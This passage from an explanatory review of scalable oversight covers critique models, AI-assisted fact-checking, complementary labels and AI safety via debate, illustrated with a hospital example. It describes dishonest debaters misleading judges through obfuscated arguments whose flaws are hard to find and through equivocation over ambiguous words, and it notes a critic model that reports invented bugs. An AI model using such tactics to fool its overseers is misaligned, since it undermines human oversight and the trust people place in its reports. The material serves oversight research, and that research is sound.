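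Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation, since they make everyone look wrong on the same questions. But they would affect people as well as models, so they don't easily explain why the models resembled each other more.

### Do critiques help people find flaws?

Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of AI assistance in 2022. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, each written to answer a question about a longer text. Some people worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model. There was no time limit.

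Some of the summaries had a planted flaw, and the person who planted it later checked whether others had found it:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped people find more flaws without making them much more likely to accept false ones. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, in texts that took at most about ten minutes to judge. Saunders and colleagues first tried asking people to compare answers but found that harder to work with, so the experiment measured how many flaws people found, not whether they chose the better of two outputs.

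The researchers also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't state. The model could both estimate the chance that an answer was flawed and write a critique of it. The researchers generated pairs of answers, kept the one from each pair that the model rated less likely to be flawed, and measured its quality. Then they repeated this, but chose between the answers based on how serious people judged the flaws stated in the critiques to be.

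For summaries, selecting by the estimates gave better answers than selecting by the critiques, which suggests that the model was detecting problems its critiques didn't mention. The gap stayed about the same size in larger models. On two of the four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, selecting by the critiques worked better.

The model's estimate may be high even when it has not identified a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer often makes mistakes. An evaluator who reads only the critiques would miss this warning, but a developer could use the estimates to decide which outputs need closer inspection.

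### Bugs and false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques of computer code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic based on GPT-4. Because the contractors had described each bug they inserted, the researchers could check whether a critique caught it without trusting a second reviewer.

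The critic caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that weren't there. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

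reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. People who edited the critic's draft often deleted comments and less often added them. These teams of human and critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how easily someone can check it. Suppose 6 of the 150 references in a report are bad, and an assistant flags 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. It will flag about 20 references, and only about five of those will be bad. At two minutes each, the evaluator can check all the flagged references in 40 minutes, compared with five hours for the full list. If she has no time to check any and picks the report with fewer flags, a false alarm counts as much against a report as a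 real error.

### Showing evidence or verdicts

An assistant can also mislead an evaluator who trusts it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that someone who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which kinds of help have this effect. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each reliably labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence.

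The fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of unassisted people. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, getting 71.3 per cent right compared with its 60.5 per cent. Using people's answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off from among those that performed best on the same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

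They then gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Search results with quoted evidence and no verdict worked best. With these, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the fact-checker was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong.

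Combining the fact-checker's answers with majority votes from people who saw this evidence gave 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.3 per cent using unassisted people's answers. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the unassisted answers came from an earlier round and people could take part more than once. By a later round, unassisted people's accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. By then, evidence no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

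### When assistance copies the model's errors

In 2026, Shi, Jain and colleagues tested assistance on a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each question. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5 per cent of questions and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of all questions, the group was right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0 per cent.

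In one form of assistance, a model offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, which more closely resembled recursive reward modelling, a model divided the question into smaller ones, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the person.

| | Three possible answers | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (62.5% unassisted) | 61.7% | 64.5% |
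| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model had already answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions into which the originals were divided, so people mostly reviewed its work.

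Shi and colleagues caution that they can't establish whether assistance caused these differences. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models in the comparison could on two of the eight question sets. An assistant's advice could therefore be worse than the model's own answer.

Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence had worked for Jain and colleagues but didn't work reliably here. Across 260 combinations of methods and tasks, even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was better overall. One likely reason is that the models' confidence only weakly predicted their errors. Sonnet was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one only 73 per cent of the time.

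These results suggest that the hospital would do better with a reference checker that shows the relevant passage from the study and leaves the verdict to the evaluator. Shi and colleagues also suggest having people record their own judgment before they see any advice. This might preserve more of their corrections, but Kivetz and Simonson's results suggest that people may interpret what they learn afterwards in favour of their first preference.

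### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Even with good assistants, there may be no one who knows enough to judge every part of a task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the judging among specialists. A specialist who can't identify the right answer may still be able to say that a particular answer is wrong. Researchers call this judgment a *complementary label*.

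Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients by choosing among five diseases, each from a different field. A heart specialist can rule out the heart disease but can't choose among the other four. For each patient, the hospital picks a disease at random and asks the relevant specialist about it. If she rules it out, the hospital checks whether the AI chose it.

These answers are enough to estimate the AI's accuracy. With five options, each patient has four wrong ones, and the specialists are equally likely to rule out any of them. A wrong diagnosis therefore matches the ruled-out disease one time in four, so

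accuracy = 1 − 4 × (share of diagnoses that match the ruled-out disease).

If 5 per cent match, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. This estimate is noisier than one based on correct answers, so in this example the hospital would need nearly five times as many labels for the same precision.

The method depends on picking the disease at random. If the hospital mostly asked about diseases that were obviously wrong, the AI would rarely have chosen them, and its accuracy would look too high. Specialists can also be biased or unsure, and their fields may overlap. The paper cites existing variants that address some of these problems.

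It also acknowledges that complementary labels may not make sense for open-ended tasks that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions. With the hospital's reports, for example, a pharmacologist could rule out one with a dangerous dosing error, and a statistician could rule out one with a meaningless pooled figure. If they rule out both reports or neither, the hospital still has to decide which is better.

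## Debate: letting two models choose what the judge inspects

In debate, two opposing models choose what the evaluator, now called the judge, inspects, and each has a reason to find the worst passage in the other's report. Assistants like the hospital's reference checker instead examine whatever someone tells them to.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate*. The proposal rests on their claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a judge who inspects one disputed point can decide a question much too large for her to inspect in full.

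### One disputed part out of eighty

Suppose reports A and B have forty parts each, with flaws in four parts of A and eight parts of B. A judge who reads four random parts of each report picks the better one only 64 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier. With a debate, she may need to read only one part:

1. B's debater claims that B has only three flawed parts, and A's debater disputes this.
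2. The judge asks B's debater how many of the three are in the first twenty parts and how many in the last twenty. It answers one and two. The true numbers are five and three.
3. A's debater picks the first twenty parts. B's debater now has to divide its one flaw between two groups of ten, and A's debater again picks a group where the number is too low.
4. After at most six divisions, they reach a single part that B's debater calls sound and A's debater calls flawed. The judge reads it.

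If a claimed total is too low, the claimed number for at least one half must also be too low, so repeated halving always leads from a false total to a false claim about a single part. The judge only has to add small numbers and read that one part. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to check a count of prime numbers that the judge could never redo.

The procedure works if A's debater knows where the flaws are, the judge recognises a flaw when she sees it, and the text she reads is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden.

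Debate can also help the judge detect omissions. Suppose A's debater says that B never discusses patients with poor kidney function. B's debater could rebut this by quoting a passage about them, so its failure to quote one is evidence that no such passage exists.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. But when each debater must defend one of two reports, one of them has to defend the worse one. The judge also can't decide from a single exposed flaw if both reports have flaws, which is why the debaters above argued about totals.

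Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They warn that people may find such debates hard to judge.

### A digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

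Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that were misleading on their own. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits better fit the revealed pixels.

The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. The liar could try all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them succeeded, so it is reasonable to compare these figures with the judge's accuracy in choosing among ten digits.

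The lying debater had to name its digit before revealing any pixels. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

The most successful lies were that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater had no way to show a gap where an 8 would have a line. These lies would probably have worked less often if debaters could also have revealed blank pixels. Rules about what debaters may reveal can therefore determine which lies an honest debater can refute.

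The experiment involved no language and no human judge. The debaters had direct access to the judge and chose their moves by searching through thousands of possible games, which a debater facing a person can't do.

### What the theorem assumes

The paper's formal result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Let q be the question and H the judge, a procedure that returns 1 to accept a claim and 0 to reject it. If one debater makes a statement x and the other replies with y, the first debater can force a win when

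there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Longer debates add more statements and replies to this formula. According to the theorem, for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Without a debate, a judge who checks a single answer can handle only problems in the class NP, which researchers believe is much smaller.

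The theorem assumes that the judge applies the chosen procedure without error, but people get tired, misread passages and favour what they already believe. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They think that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether people are that good.

The other assumption is optimal play, which means that the honest debater always finds a reply that exposes a lie if such a reply exists, even if the search would take longer than any real computer could manage. In the forty-part example, A's debater had to know which half contained the flaws.

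### Judges who had not read the story

Four groups of experiments have tested debate on people with limited access to the facts. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take tens of minutes to read. The researchers cut the choices for each question to one right answer and one plausible wrong one.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had professional writers argue for each answer and pick up to three quotations to support it. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some judges also saw both sides' quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. Quotations alone raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding the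 arguments didn't raise it further.

These arguments didn't respond to each other, so the team added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time when they had only the story and quotations, and 72.2 per cent when they also had the arguments and replies. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

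In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. She saw only what the debaters wrote and short quotations that the software had verified. On average, the quotations revealed 3.5 per cent of the story. The debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team. They replied to each other and to the judge until she chose to end the debate.

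The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

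In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. At each turn, one model wrote 16 arguments and another chose the most persuasive. The judge again saw only the arguments and quotations, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

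The judges in all of these experiments had little reason to hold a view about the answer in advance. Irving and colleagues had worried that a debater might open with a falsehood the judge already believes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite.

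Judges were right 63.2 per cent of the time before a debate and 70.1 per cent after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Judges with mainstream beliefs did 15.2 percentage points better after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics did 4.7 points better, but that difference could be due to chance.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the text | Compared with | Accuracy: comparison → debate |
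|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument each | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | Story and quotations | 72–74% → 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | Story for up to five minutes, quotations | Story and quotations | 75% → 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Certified quotations only | Consultancy | 74% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Certified quotations only | Consultancy | 80% → 78% |
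| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations only | Consultancy | 78% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources the debaters cited | Consultancy | 60% → 70% |

### Why the results differ

Parrish's team tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the evidence that both sides selected, while the other teams tested whether a second adviser helps a judge whose only adviser is wrong half the time. Both answers could be right, because most of debate's benefit may come from the quotations if the two opposing debaters choose them well. Michael's and Khan's main comparisons had no group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so they can't show how much the arguments added.

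Parrish's judges could also search the story themselves, and reading the arguments left them less time to do so. Some came to distrust the arguments, and 21 of the 91 people who answered a survey said they had ignored them.

The skill of the debaters matters too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people, debate was no better than consultancy. About a third of what the GPT-4 debaters quoted was repetition. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. They were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

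Khan's team tested whether better debaters help the right answer or the wrong one by having 20 versions of several language models debate each other before a model judge. All of them won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When the judge heard from only a single consultant, however, more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

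This encouraging result has two limits. The models had already been through RLHF, which may have made them better at arguing for the truth. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by selecting among their arguments, whereas a developer would train them on the judge's verdicts. Bowman's slides in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describe an early test of such training at Anthropic, in which each debater gave one long argument and a language model judged. The judge's accuracy rose from 73 to 78 per cent during training, even though the dishonest debaters also improved.

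In a third of the wrong verdicts in Michael's human debates, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the other side had no chance to answer. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Requiring another round would easily fix the first problem. The second is more serious for the hospital, because the judge can't tell a weak case from a strong one presented badly.

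All the positive results also depend on evidence the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. The hospital can let the judge open a cited study, but a model may also rely on knowledge from its training that it can't trace to any source.

### When the adviser is usually right

The comparison with consultancy favours debate because the adviser is wrong half the time, and real models are right more often than that on many questions. Rahman and colleagues report that after a consultancy, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. If people trusted an adviser to the same extent however often it was right, consultancy would match debate's 70 per cent accuracy with an adviser that was right about 70 per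 cent of the time, and would beat it with a better one.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it thinks is right. They know of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model as an open consultant.

Their own experiments didn't change that. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time.

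In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They were right 73 per cent of the time with this guidance and 74 per cent without it. If they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

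Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when the search was unlikely to find an error, and specialists judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions would lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

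Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Anthropic's 2022 trial, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). The researchers suspect that people answered when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the chatbot said, though people may also send more messages about harder questions. If the researchers are right, the trial provides little evidence about whether people can catch a model's mistakes. A judge who defers to the model also can't correct its mistakes in training.

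Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, but the results suggest that, as a precaution, the hospital should keep the judge from learning which report the system prefers until she has heard both sides.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this an *obfuscated argument* and had no remedy for it.

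*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the claim into forty smaller ones, each saying that the number has no factor in a certain range. The opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so one of the forty claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take too long for any computer. The opponent has to guess which claim is false, with a one in forty chance of being right. The debater who made the claims may be unable to identify the false one either.

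When an opponent says that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere but can't point to it, the judge has no good rule for whom to believe. If she sides with the opponent, anyone can defeat a correct argument by saying the same thing, but if she accepts the argument until someone finds the mistake, false claims win whenever their mistakes are too hard to find.

The hospital could have the same problem. Report A's estimate of the bleeding risk might come from a statistical model with forty steps. B's debater might detect from a simpler calculation that the estimate is wrong, but be unable to find the faulty step.

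An AI system wouldn't always be able to write everything out in a form that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to check may have a human-readable version too long for the system to produce.

In the OpenAI experiments, debaters also exploited ambiguous words. Suppose A's debater says that the drug is "safe". If its opponent cites bleeding, the debater says it was only talking about deaths. If the opponent cites deaths, the debater says it meant deaths caused by the drug. The proposed remedy is *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from before the objection came up. That copy has to define "safe" without knowing which meaning will later be convenient.

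The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the method is hard to test on people, partly because a human debater can't return to an earlier state of mind the way a developer can reload a saved copy of a model. AISI lists repeating the original result as an open task. Michael's experiments didn't use the method.

### Estimating each step instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One model, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks a probability that it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues with the claim it belongs to.

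In the example with forty ranges, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 97.5 per cent. This allows for one false claim among the forty, which is enough to reject the conclusion that the number is prime. A prover that can't find the factor can't tell which probabilities are too high or too low, so it has nothing to gain by challenging one, and it no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw it can't find.

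Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this efficiently. Roughly, it runs the prover's own strategy repeatedly and does a modest amount of extra computation. It never has to solve the hard problem the prover has hidden.

But the honest prover now has a problem even if the number is prime and all forty claims are true. The estimator can still give each claim a 97.5 per cent chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are true is then only 0.975^40, or 36 per cent. The prover can challenge one estimate, but raising it from 97.5 to 100 per cent hardly changes the combined probability.

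The method therefore requires the honest prover to have a *stable* argument, which AISI describes as one where small changes in the inputs don't change the output drastically. An argument that fails if any of its forty steps fails isn't stable. A claim that at least 30 of a report's 40 main references support the text is much more stable, because it remains almost certain even if each reference has only a 97.5 per cent chance of being sound. For the hospital, this requirement favours reports whose conclusions rest on several independent lines of evidence.

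AISI's research agenda says nobody had tested prover-estimator debate empirically, and it proposes a trial with human participants. It also says AISI's researchers knew of no earlier experiments on how small changes affect human judgments in oversight methods like debate.

Some small changes would probably matter. In Kivetz and Simonson's experiments, filling in missing facts with middling values reversed which laptop most people chose. Khan's team found that the order of the debaters strongly affected language models acting as judges, so the team had them judge each debate in both orders. Researchers could run a similar test on people by rewording one argument or replacing a quotation with an equally good one, then comparing the verdicts of groups that saw different versions.

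### Verdicts on three or more outputs

The judge sees different properties in each debate. The debaters for A and B might argue about references, while those for B and C argue about statistics. The verdicts still need not form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). If every verdict matches the one the judge would reach after inspecting both outputs in full, and those full-inspection verdicts are consistent, then the debate verdicts are consistent too.

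Short debates don't guarantee this. For example, of the earlier outputs, X scores 3 for accuracy, 2 for sourcing and 1 for clarity. On the same properties, Y scores 2, 1 and 3, and Z scores 1, 3 and 2. Each debater may reveal one property and picks the one on which its output leads by the most. The judge adds up the leads she sees.

| Debate | First debater reveals | Second debater reveals | Winner |
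|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Accuracy, a lead of 1 | Clarity, a lead of 2 | Y |
| Y against Z | Accuracy, a lead of 1 | Sourcing, a lead of 2 | Z |
| Z against X | Sourcing, a lead of 1 | Accuracy, a lead of 2 | X |

The verdicts form a cycle, although the three outputs have equal totals. Both debaters played as well as the rules allowed, and the judge correctly added up what she saw. If each debater could reveal a second property, the losing side would show its other lead of 1, and every debate would end in a tie.

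The human experiments can't show how often this happens, because each question had only two possible answers. A developer could find out by taking sets of three outputs and holding a debate between each pair. If A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, no single ranking could fit all three verdicts. The developer could then allow those debates more rounds or inspect the outputs in full.
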